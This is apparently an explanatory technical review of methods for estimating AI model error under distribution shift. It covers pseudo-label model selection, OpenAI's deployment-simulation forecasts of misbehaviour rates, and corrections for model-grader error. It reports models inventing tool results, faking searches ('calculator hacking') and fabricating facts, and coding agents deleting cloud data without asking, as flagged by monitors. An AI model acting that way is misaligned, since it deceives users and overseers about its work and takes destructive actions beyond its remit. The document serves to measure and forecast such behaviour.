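| Selection method | Exponent (standard error) | Implied fall in excess risk from n = 2,000 to 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 0.587 (0.029) | 5.1-fold |
| Oracle | 0.565 (0.034) | 4.8-fold |
| Ordinary hold-out | 0.478 (0.030) | 3.8-fold |

The difference between pseudo-labels and the oracle is well within the margin of error, while the difference between pseudo-labels and hold-out is statistically significant. The oracle is a demanding comparison because it uses the true curve without noise, whereas real labels from deployment would be noisy. An exponent describes how quickly the error falls, not how high it started, so a slightly larger exponent doesn't mean pseudo-labels beat the oracle.

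### Why bias does more harm than noise

Wang's main theorem about selection is an *oracle inequality*, a bound on how much worse the selected model can be than the best candidate. With high probability,

√(excess risk of selected model) ≤ √(excess risk of best candidate) + C √(1/n_eff + 1/N)

Here n_eff is the transfer sample size, the number of labelled deployment examples that would be as useful as the labelled evaluation data. The factor C depends on the noise, the complexity of the true curve, and logarithms of the sample sizes. The last term accounts for the error added by using pseudo-labels instead of the truth.

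To see why this price can be small, take two candidates, a and b, and write e_i for the error in the pseudo-label of input x_i. Expanding the squares gives

score(a) − score(b) = (true difference between a and b) − (2/N) Σ [a(x_i) − b(x_i)] e_i

The true difference is the difference in scores if every pseudo-label were correct. Pseudo-label errors affect the comparison only through the last sum, which is large when the errors are correlated with the gap between the two candidates. Errors that are as often positive as negative mostly cancel.

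Suppose there are 10,000 deployment inputs. Candidate a is right on all of them, and candidate b is 0.2 too high on all of them, so the true difference in their scores is 0.04. If the pseudo-labels have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, they typically change the estimated difference by about 0.002, and a still scores clearly better. If instead every pseudo-label is 0.1 too high, the estimated difference shrinks by 0.04, and the candidates tie. The noisy labels have 25 times the mean squared error of the biased ones (0.25 against 0.01), but they are far better for choosing between a and b.

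The errors of a real imputation model are not independent, because neighbouring inputs share the same nearby training points. In the extreme case where all 10,000 inputs share one random error, nothing cancels, and noise does as much harm as bias. Wang's general bound allows for this. For m fixed candidates and any imputation model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error of selected ≤ error of best + 2 × (bias of pseudo-labels) + c V √(log(m/δ) / N)

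In this bound, errors and bias are root-mean-square values over the N deployment inputs, and c is a constant. V measures how strongly the random errors can line up with any single pattern across the inputs. The last term shrinks as N grows if the errors are independent, because V stays constant, but not if all the inputs share one error, because V then grows like √N. The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm, so trying many penalties increases the bound only slightly.

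With kernel ridge regression, the random errors spread over many patterns, and each pattern carries only a small share. Suppose P and Q are the same and there are 10,000 labelled points with evenly spread inputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Wang's formulas then give the imputation model a mean squared error of about 0.01, five times the best candidate's 0.002, but the pseudo-labels add only about 0.0001 to the bound on the selected model's excess risk. An imputation model can therefore predict much worse than the best candidate and still be accurate enough to find it.

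The developer should therefore *undersmooth* the imputation model, which means giving it a smaller penalty than would be best for prediction. This reduces the bias of the pseudo-labels but increases their variance. A heavily smoothed imputation model would be especially misleading, because it would flatten the curve in the same places as the heavily smoothed candidates, so its pseudo-labels would agree with their predictions.

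In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, Weill and Wang (2026) tested this advice in a simulation with yes-or-no outcomes, 16,000 labelled points and 50 runs. They changed only the imputation model's penalty.

| Imputation penalty | Excess risk of the selected model |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.012 |
| 0.00001 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.114 |

A penalty ten times too small made almost no difference, while one a hundred times too large made the excess risk ten times higher. Weill and Wang's rule of thumb is to give the imputation model the smallest penalty on the list used for the candidate models, which here was about 0.000006. The developer can apply this rule without deployment labels. With little data, the variance also matters, so for a dataset of 900 raisins they averaged the scores over repeated splits of the labelled data to reduce it.

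### What the labelled data are worth

The transfer sample size n_eff is the largest number t, up to n, for which

t · E_Q[g²] ≤ n · E_P[g²] + μ²‖g‖²  for every function g that the model could represent

Wang writes this condition in an equivalent form with matrices. The function g represents a possible error in the fitted curve. The larger this error is on the evaluation inputs, the better the n labelled points can detect it, and n · E_P[g²] measures this. The left side is the corresponding quantity for t labelled points from deployment. The last term reflects the assumption that the true curve isn't too rough, which makes very rough errors implausible even where there are no labelled points. The constant μ² depends on the noise and the scale of the problem, and equals 1 in the examples below.

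If no input is more than B times as common in deployment as in the evaluation, then E_Q[g²] can't exceed B · E_P[g²]. The condition therefore holds for t = n/B, and

n_eff ≥ n/B

In Wang's first simulation, B is 5, so the 500 labelled points are equivalent to at least 100 from deployment. In the running example, the largest weight is 2.67, so 1,000 labelled prompts would be equivalent to at least 375 from deployment for fitting a model. The weight-based sample size for the same prompts was higher, at 633, because it averages over all the prompts, while the guarantee of 375 comes from the agentic tasks, which the evaluation covers worst.

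Now suppose evaluation inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every deployment input is exactly 0.5. The importance weight has no finite value at 0.5, and no labelled point is likely to fall exactly there, so weighting would have no labelled data to use. Wang shows that n_eff is nevertheless about √n.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. With 10,000 labelled points, about 100 lie in a window of width 0.01 around 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of those 100 labels has a standard error of 0.1. A curve whose total squared slope is at most 1 can change by no more than 0.1 across the window, so treating all 100 points as measurements at 0.5 adds a bias of at most 0.1. A wider window would reduce the noise but could increase the bias, and a narrower one would do the opposite. The 10,000 points therefore give about as accurate an estimate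 at 0.5 as 100 measurements taken there.

No method can improve on this rate. Wang compares a flat curve with one that has a small triangular bump at 0.5. For 10,000 points, the bump would be 0.01 wide and 0.05 high. Only about 100 noisy points would fall within its width, too few to tell the two curves apart reliably.

The transfer sample size also depends on the direction of the shift. Wang considers a linear model with many features, whose variances fall off slowly in one setting and quickly in the other. If the labelled data come from the more varied setting, n_eff is close to n and the bound on the excess risk shrinks like n^(−4/5). If they come from the less varied one, n_eff is about √n and the bound shrinks like n^(−1/3). At n = 10,000, ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.0006 and 0.046. Part of the difference is because the varied setting is harder to predict in, but the result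 still supports using a broad evaluation set.

None of these results requires overlap, but without it the bounds they give can be too loose to use. Suppose that evaluation inputs all lie between 0 and 0.5 and every deployment input is 1. A curve could be correct up to 0.5 and then drift away from the truth, and no labelled point would reveal the error. With the total-squared-slope penalty, n_eff is then at most 2, however many labelled points there are, which makes the bound useless. If the developer could instead assume that the truth is a straight line through zero, 1,200 labelled points would be worth about 100 from deployment, because a line fitted to the evaluation data also determines the value at 1. That information comes entirely from the assumption about the curve's shape, which the developer can't check without labels from deployment.

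The transfer sample size also determines how well the final model predicts. For curves with a bounded total squared slope and deployment inputs spread evenly over the range, Wang's bound on the excess risk is, up to logarithms and constants,

n_eff^(−2/3) + 1/N

In the larger simulation, n/B equals n^(2/3), so a similar calculation gives a worst-case exponent of 4/9, or about 0.44. All three selection methods, including hold-out, did better than this because a cosine is easier to fit than the worst curve the bound allows. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how tight the bound is.

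Few unlabelled inputs are needed. Weill and Wang calculate that with 10,000 labelled points, the 1/N term becomes negligible at about 464 deployment inputs if the shift is mild. If it is so severe that n_eff is only about 100, roughly 22 are enough, because the scarcity of useful labels then limits accuracy much more. (Both figures again leave out constants and logarithms.)

### Failures, counts and soft labels

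Wang's proof is for numerical outcomes and squared error. In most safety evaluations the outcome is pass or fail, or sometimes a count, such as the number of false statements in a response. Weill and Wang extend the method to *generalised linear models*, a family that includes logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes and Poisson regression for counts. They keep the same steps but replace squared error with a loss based on the probability that the model gives to the outcome. For logistic regression, f(x) is the log-odds of failure, and the score becomes

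score(f) = (1/N) Σ [log(1 + e^f(x_i)) − ỹ_i f(x_i)]

The pseudo-label ỹ_i is now the probability of failure that the imputation model predicts, such as 0.2. This is a *soft label*. Rounding it to 0 or 1, as many machine-learning methods do, would give a *hard label*.

Rounding the pseudo-labels to 0 or 1 would distort the selection by rewarding overconfident candidates. Suppose an input has a true failure probability of 20%, and two candidates predict 20% and 1%. The rounded label is 0, meaning no failure, which gives the correct candidate a log loss of 0.22 and the overconfident one a lower loss of 0.01. With a soft label of 0.2, the correct candidate has the lower loss, 0.50 against 0.93. In the running example, the failure rates for the three kinds of prompt are 1%, 6% and 20%. Even if an imputation model estimated all three perfectly, rounding would label every prompt a success, and the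 best-scoring candidate would be the one that predicted the lowest failure probabilities.

Extending the result to logistic regression needed a new proof. Kernel ridge regression has an explicit formula for the fitted curve, which splits its error into bias and noise. Logistic regression has no such formula, and its error includes a further term that depends on the fitted curve. Weill and Wang first show that the fitted curve must lie close to the true one, and then that this extra term is small when it does. The resulting bound again favours undersmoothing, and the excess risk falls at the same rate in n_eff as before.

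The constants are less favourable when failures are rare, because they grow with the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss over the range of log-odds that the proof covers. For logistic regression, this ratio is at least about 2,450 if some inputs have a failure probability of 1%, and about 250,000 if some have a failure probability of 0.1%. The method may still choose well in such cases, but the theorem gives little assurance that it will.

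Weill and Wang also assume a form of overlap that Wang's theorem did not need. Evaluation inputs must be able to fall arbitrarily close to any deployment input. This rules out the case in which evaluation inputs stop at 0.5 and deployment inputs are all at 1. The assumption is weaker than an upper bound on the importance weights, and the case with every deployment input at 0.5 still satisfies it because the evaluation inputs surround that point.

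Simulations tested how well the logistic version works under severe shifts. They used 4,000 to 32,000 labelled points, with 100 runs at each size, and a density ratio B that grew with n at different rates.

| Density ratio B | B at n = 32,000 | Exponent, pseudo-labels | Exponent, oracle | Exponent, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^0.40 | 63 | 0.546 | 0.523 | 0.439 |
| n^0.50 | 179 | 0.386 | 0.369 | 0.285 |
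| n^0.65 | 848 | 0.301 | 0.176 | 0.008 |

The standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.07. In the last row, an eightfold increase in labelled data only raises the number of points in the right half from about 18 to 38. Hold-out barely improves with the extra data, while pseudo-labelling keeps improving. At 32,000 points, pseudo-labelling has an excess risk of 0.043, compared with 0.136 for hold-out and 0.027 for the oracle. Pseudo-labelling has the steeper slope, but its excess risk is still about 60% higher than the oracle's, so imperfect labels can noticeably increase excess risk even in a simulation that meets every assumption.

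### No density ratio to estimate

The best argument for pseudo-labelling is that the developer does not have to estimate a density ratio or know how large the shift is. The ratio is hardest to estimate when the inputs have many features and the two settings differ a lot, which is also when a correction matters most. With pseudo-labelling, the developer only has to train an imputation model to predict outcomes from labelled data, and the theory gives a simple rule for setting the model's penalty.

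Wang's result is more impressive when compared with earlier theory. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) had already shown that kernel ridge regression can achieve the best possible error rate under covariate shift. But the analyst had to set the penalty using B, the largest density ratio, which Wang notes is generally hard to estimate from a finite sample. The lower bound that Ma and colleagues proved applies even to methods that know B and the whole deployment distribution. Wang's method reaches the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, with only a sample of unlabelled inputs. So, at least in this setting, not knowing the size of the shift barely worsens the error rate.

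The guarantee is narrower when the density ratio is unbounded and only its mean square is finite. Ma and colleagues proved that, in this case, a version of kernel ridge regression with clipped weights is optimal under an extra condition on the kernel. Wang leaves open whether pseudo-labelling can match that result.

Pseudo-labels also make it practical to choose a model for each new customer, because the developer trains the candidates and the imputation model before seeing any deployment data. When a customer arrives with a different mix of inputs, the developer only has to compute pseudo-labels for a sample of those inputs and compare the candidates' scores. A hospital group could choose a different version of a diagnostic model for each hospital without retraining any models.

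The theorems assume covariate shift, and the full guarantees also require that the true curve is in the class the models can represent. Weill and Wang also tried the method outside that theory, using it to decide when to stop training a neural network on medical images. They report that it did better than importance weighting on the raisin data.

For language models, the method works best when all the candidates predict the same thing. A developer choosing between filters that estimate whether a prompt is dangerous could give each prompt one soft label and score every filter against it. Two chatbots write different responses to the same prompt, and one can fail where the other succeeds, so they can't share a label. The imputation model would have to predict separately whether each response fails. The developer would then be comparing two estimated failure rates, which Wang's theorems don't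 cover.

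## The case for testing on real deployment inputs

Importance weighting and pseudo-labelling both try to correct results from a mix of inputs that doesn't match deployment. A developer whose service already has users can avoid most of this correction by running the new model on prompts that people sent to the current one and grading its responses. Because each chatbot is graded on its own responses, this also avoids the problem that two chatbots can't share a pseudo-label.

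In the running example, grading 1,000 randomly chosen deployment prompts would on average give the same 4.9% failure rate as importance weighting. The developer would only have to count the failures, and the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points instead of 1. But the developer would have to obtain 1,000 new verdicts and assume that future prompts will resemble the sampled ones.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), calling it *deployment simulation*. They studied the GPT-5 series Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer.

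### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message. This is the *prefix*.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any that matter to the list.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, apply it to the replies, and use the share that fails as the forecast.
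5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The notation r(X → Y) means the rate at which model X misbehaves on prefixes from model Y's deployment, and r(X) means the rate at which X misbehaves in its own deployment. For GPT-5.4, the forecast of r(5.4) was r(5.4 → 5.2).

The team analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

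GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. All are uncommon, with rates from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's real traffic. If a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a replay of 200,000 conversations would turn up about 20 failures, and chance alone would typically shift the estimated rate by about 22%.

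### What the forecasts had to beat

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two forecasting baselines that take less work. The previous-rate baseline assumes that every behaviour stays exactly as common as it was with the last model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult test conversations, which covers nine of the disallowed-content categories.

Models fail far more often on the challenging prompts than in use, so the team had to convert one rate into the other. For each category they fitted a line

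log(rate in use) = α log(rate on challenging prompts) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That is two coefficients from three points, so the converted rates are shaky.

The team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the main forecasts were blind to the outcomes, though not made entirely before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

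### Better on direction than on rates

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the nine categories covered by both the simulation and the challenging prompts, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases over the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

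Three of the baseline's six misses were for extremism. No model had failed on any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so the baseline predicted no change. In the other ten cases the gap was much smaller, with the simulation right in nine and the baseline in seven. But a test set that gives no warning about extremist content, which became more than five times as common with GPT-5.4, has a serious weakness. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the baseline in 9.

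The forecasts of actual rates are harder to assess. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. A forecast with that error would put a true rate of 10 at either 15 or 6.7.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that puts fabricated facts near the top and extremism near the bottom will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates imply a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

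The formal tests used the log loss, averaged over replies. For a forecast p and an observed rate r, it is

loss = −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)]

The team averaged the difference in loss across the categories, then checked how often randomly flipping the sign of each category's difference would produce an average at least as favourable to the simulation.

| Stage of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Simulation beats previous rates | p-value | Simulation beats challenging prompts | p-value |
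|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, more realistic replay | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors in the inputs | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not significantly beat the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that nothing will change, at any stage. It did better against the challenging-prompts baseline, but that evidence weakened when Williams and colleagues found a coding error that had put this baseline at a disadvantage. They corrected the error after seeing the outcomes, so they say the last result shouldn't count as confirmatory. They also corrected a transcription error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which had made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was.

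Some of the individual forecasts explain the tie with the previous-rate baseline. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

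Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. But log loss gives the most weight to common behaviours, and the simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour 21-fold, which implied that it had nearly disappeared when it had tripled. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by about threefold.

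Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a release decision.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the behaviours that changed most, arguing reasonably that large changes matter most to a developer. The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. But this way of dividing the categories favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every category of the first group and by less than that in the second. Before release, the developer doesn't know which categories belong to which group.

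Calculator hacking, a new kind of misbehaviour, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. This is encouraging but thin evidence that such audits can find new kinds of misbehaviour, because calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

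### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the old prefixes differ from the new ones, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the prefix error, because the two simulations use the same model and replay environment and differ only in the source of the conversations. The second is the environment error, because it compares the same model on replayed and real conversations from the same deployment. The two errors can cancel, so if the old prefixes doubled a rate and the replay environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

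Prefix error comes from a difference in the mix of inputs between testing and use, which weighting could in principle correct. Environment error arises when the same prefix leads to failure at different rates in testing and in use. This breaks the covariate-shift assumption, so weighting the prefixes can't correct it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. Without environment error, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues had generated the replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves users, and they suspect that this was the main cause. They have since fixed it. The large errors therefore look fixable, but the 2.5-fold figure comes from decomposing the observed errors, and new forecasts would have to confirm it.

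A developer can't calculate the environment error for an unreleased model, but it can replay the previous model on that model's own conversations and compare the simulated rates with the real ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 when it prepared its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content, which was mostly consistent with chance, and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large for chance to explain. OpenAI's comparison of the two models' simulated rates cancels only the distortions that affect both equally. It doesn't help if the new model uses a tool that the old one ignored and the replay simulates that tool badly.

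More recent conversations might reduce the prefix error. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, nearly six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began. The median week-to-week variation in rates within a single deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during deployments, so this variation did not come only from changes in what users asked.

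### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat mostly requires text. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Recreating that state in full may be impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would let it do the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

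Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, replaying work originally done by GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the candidate. To make its answers realistic, the simulator had

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any temporary faults;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands;
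- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 two versions of the end of a session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A perfect simulation would score 50%.

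Even if a judge can't tell a simulation from real deployment, an agent could still misbehave at a different rate in it. The team therefore also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found rates of misaligned behaviour similar to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words). This comparison is more relevant evidence than the judge's guesses, because the developer wants to predict these rates.

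The team sampled only sessions for which it had the full state of the code. Tasks that depended heavily on outside systems may be both harder to reconstruct and more dangerous, so success on the reconstructed sessions doesn't guarantee success on the rest.

### A public substitute for private logs

Only the company that runs a service has its users' conversations. An outside auditor can't get around this with importance weighting or pseudo-labels, since both methods need a sample of deployment inputs. Williams and colleagues tested whether a public collection of conversations could substitute for such a sample.

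WildChat's creators collected its conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to people who agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The misbehaviour rates estimated from these replies differed from the rates later observed in ChatGPT by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

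This is a surprisingly good result for prompts that were about two years old. It would let an auditor distinguish a behaviour that occurs in one reply in 500 from one that occurs in one in 50,000, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a rate had risen by half.

Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and the graders for misaligned behaviour relied on it. Without the reasoning, the average error in these categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well, because its contributors were using ChatGPT. The team didn't test WildChat on another company's traffic or on agents.

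### Forecasts for later models

Williams and colleagues scored forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were several releases old when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November 2026. OpenAI has continued to use the method, but its later forecasts have been checked less.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content on production-like traffic. By the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those estimates fairly with the real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future. Until it does, each improvement to the simulation can make it impossible to score the previous forecasts.

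OpenAI made a rougher check on GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent. The simulation indicated that the model would take more severity 3 actions than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees began using the model, OpenAI's monitoring showed increases of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation that replayed 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replays at severity 3 or above, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. With counts this small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about risk within the company and warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety in external use, because employees and customers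 use the models for different work.

The simulated tools were also less convincing in these later tests. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra, compared with 49.5% in the original study. However, the later tests used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and the original study used GPT-5.4, so the drop may be due to a better judge rather than worse simulations.

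### Old prefixes and single replies

Replaying real conversations leaves two assumptions in place even if the environment is perfect. One is that people will use the new model as they used the old one. Users may bring harder tasks to a more capable model, and a new tool or a news event can change what they ask about. Suppose the new model in the running example handles emotional conversations better, and users hear about it. If the share of emotional conversations doubles to 20% and the share of short questions falls by the same amount, the failure rate is 6.8%, not the 4.9% predicted from the replay. The developer could reweight the replay results to any mix they expect, but they can't learn the new mix from old conversations.

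The study's evidence on this point comes from successive models in one series, used through the same product. Williams and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The method also needs earlier conversations to replay, which a company launching its first product doesn't have.

The other assumption is that a single reply can represent a whole conversation. In a replay, the candidate may take over at the twentieth message of a conversation the old model conducted. If the candidate tends to encourage dependence a little more in every reply, its own earlier replies would have changed the conversation by then. The team reports that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

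The error decomposition is somewhat reassuring here too. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, the earlier replies in each prefix came from GPT-5.4, whereas in the forecast they came from GPT-5.2. The prefix error therefore includes the effect of the wrong model's earlier replies as well as any change in what users asked, and together these produced an error of at most about 2.5-fold. The error might be larger for two models that differed more in manner.

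A developer also has to convert a rate per reply into a rate per conversation to estimate how many conversations a failure will affect. If conversations have 20 replies each and failures occur independently, 10 failures per 100,000 replies means about 200 affected conversations per 100,000. If failures cluster in a few long conversations, far fewer people encounter them, but those who do encounter several.

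## Ranking models is not measuring their error

Replaying old conversations gives a developer an estimated failure rate. Wang's method instead scores each candidate model by the average squared difference between its predictions and the pseudo-labels. These scores can rank the candidates correctly even when they are several times higher than the candidates' actual errors.

### What the selection score contains

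Suppose the true curve has the value t_i at deployment input x_i, and the pseudo-label there is off by e_i, so that ỹ_i = t_i + e_i. Expanding the square gives

score(f) = (1/N) Σ [f(x_i) − t_i]² + (1/N) Σ e_i² − (2/N) Σ [f(x_i) − t_i] e_i

= excess risk of f + imputation error − cross term

The imputation error is the mean squared error of the imputation model. It doesn't depend on the candidate f, so it adds the same amount to every candidate's score and can't change the ranking. The cross term is close to zero if the errors in the pseudo-labels are unrelated to the candidate's errors.

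| Candidate | Excess risk | Imputation error | Score, if the cross term is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.050 | about 0.060 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.050 | about 0.070 |

The scores correctly favour A. But A's score is six times its excess risk, and a developer who compared the two scores would think A only slightly better than B, when A has half B's excess risk. Subtracting the 0.050 would fix this, but the developer can't measure that amount without the true values that the pseudo-labels replaced.

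Even the ranking depends on the cross term being small. With these numbers, the cross term could in principle be as large as 0.045 for A and 0.063 for B, positive or negative, which is more than enough to reverse the ranking. Wang's guarantee holds because random errors in the pseudo-labels mostly cancel in this term.

Undersmoothing the imputation model makes the scores worse as measures of error. It reduces the bias that could distort the ranking, but it adds variance to the imputation error. In the earlier example with 10,000 labelled points, the best candidate had an excess risk of about 0.002 and the imputation model had an error of about 0.01, so the candidate would score about 0.012.

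With real outcomes from deployment, the middle term would be the variance of the noise in the outcomes, which belongs in the deployment error because the model will face the same noise in use. In Wang's simulations this variance is 1, so candidates with excess risks of 0.010 and 0.020 have deployment errors of 1.010 and 1.020. Scores of 0.060 and 0.070 would be far too low as estimates of deployment error.

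### Imputing the failure rate itself

Imputation can estimate an error rate if the developer changes what the imputation model predicts. Instead of the right answer to each input, it predicts m(x), the chance that the model under test fails on x. The developer trains it on the evaluation results, applies it to the deployment inputs and averages:

imputed average = (1/N) Σ m̂(x_j)

Here m̂ is the predicted chance of failure. Ulichney and Coston prove that if the predictions are correct, and covariate shift and overlap hold, the average over Q is exactly the deployment error. In the running example, the predicted chances are 1%, 6% and 20%, and the average is

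50% × 1% + 40% × 6% + 10% × 20% = 4.9%

This equals the importance-weighted estimate because, with three kinds of prompt, the two methods do the same arithmetic in a different order. When no two prompts are alike, the methods differ, and a developer may be much better at predicting when the AI system fails than at estimating how common each input is, or the reverse.

As in model selection, random errors in the predictions largely cancel, but shared errors don't. Undersmoothing therefore helps here too, although it makes the selection score a poor measure of error. Wang notes that Wang and Kim had earlier used a lightly penalised imputation model to estimate an average outcome.

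### A model grader is an imputation model

A model grader's verdict is a pseudo-label for a human verdict that nobody collected, so the share of responses it flags is an imputed average. Let r be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches, and a the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = s r + a (1 − r)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses, and the model fails once in 10,000 responses. The developer would then measure a failure rate of about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the true rate, because false alarms far outnumber real failures. If the true rate doubled, the measured rate would rise by only 8%.

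Above a failure rate of about 1%, the same grader underestimates the rate instead of overestimating it, because the failures it misses outnumber its false alarms. In the running example, the true rate is 4.9% and the grader's estimate is 4.5%.

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, they can solve the equation for r:

r = (flagged share − a) / (s − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. In the example, the correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 1 in 10,000.

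That calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so it needs a very accurate value for a. A developer who believed the false-alarm rate was 0.11% when it was really 0.10% would calculate a negative failure rate. Even if people checked 400,000 acceptable responses to measure the false-alarm rate, the standard error of the corrected figure would be more than half the failure rate. Having people check a random sample of 400,000 responses and counting the failures, without a grader, would give a standard error of about 16% of the failure rate.

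Lee and colleagues asked whether a developer with a fixed number of human verdicts should use them to measure the grader's error rates and correct its estimate, or should just count the failures among the human verdicts. They assumed that the grader's own verdicts are free and unlimited. If the grader is equally reliable on good and bad responses, the correction gives a more precise estimate only when the grader is right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half of all responses fail. At a failure rate of 4.9%, the threshold from their formula rises to about 96%.

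They also measured seven graders on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. None was accurate enough to beat counting the human votes. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so the result depends on the task as well as the grader.

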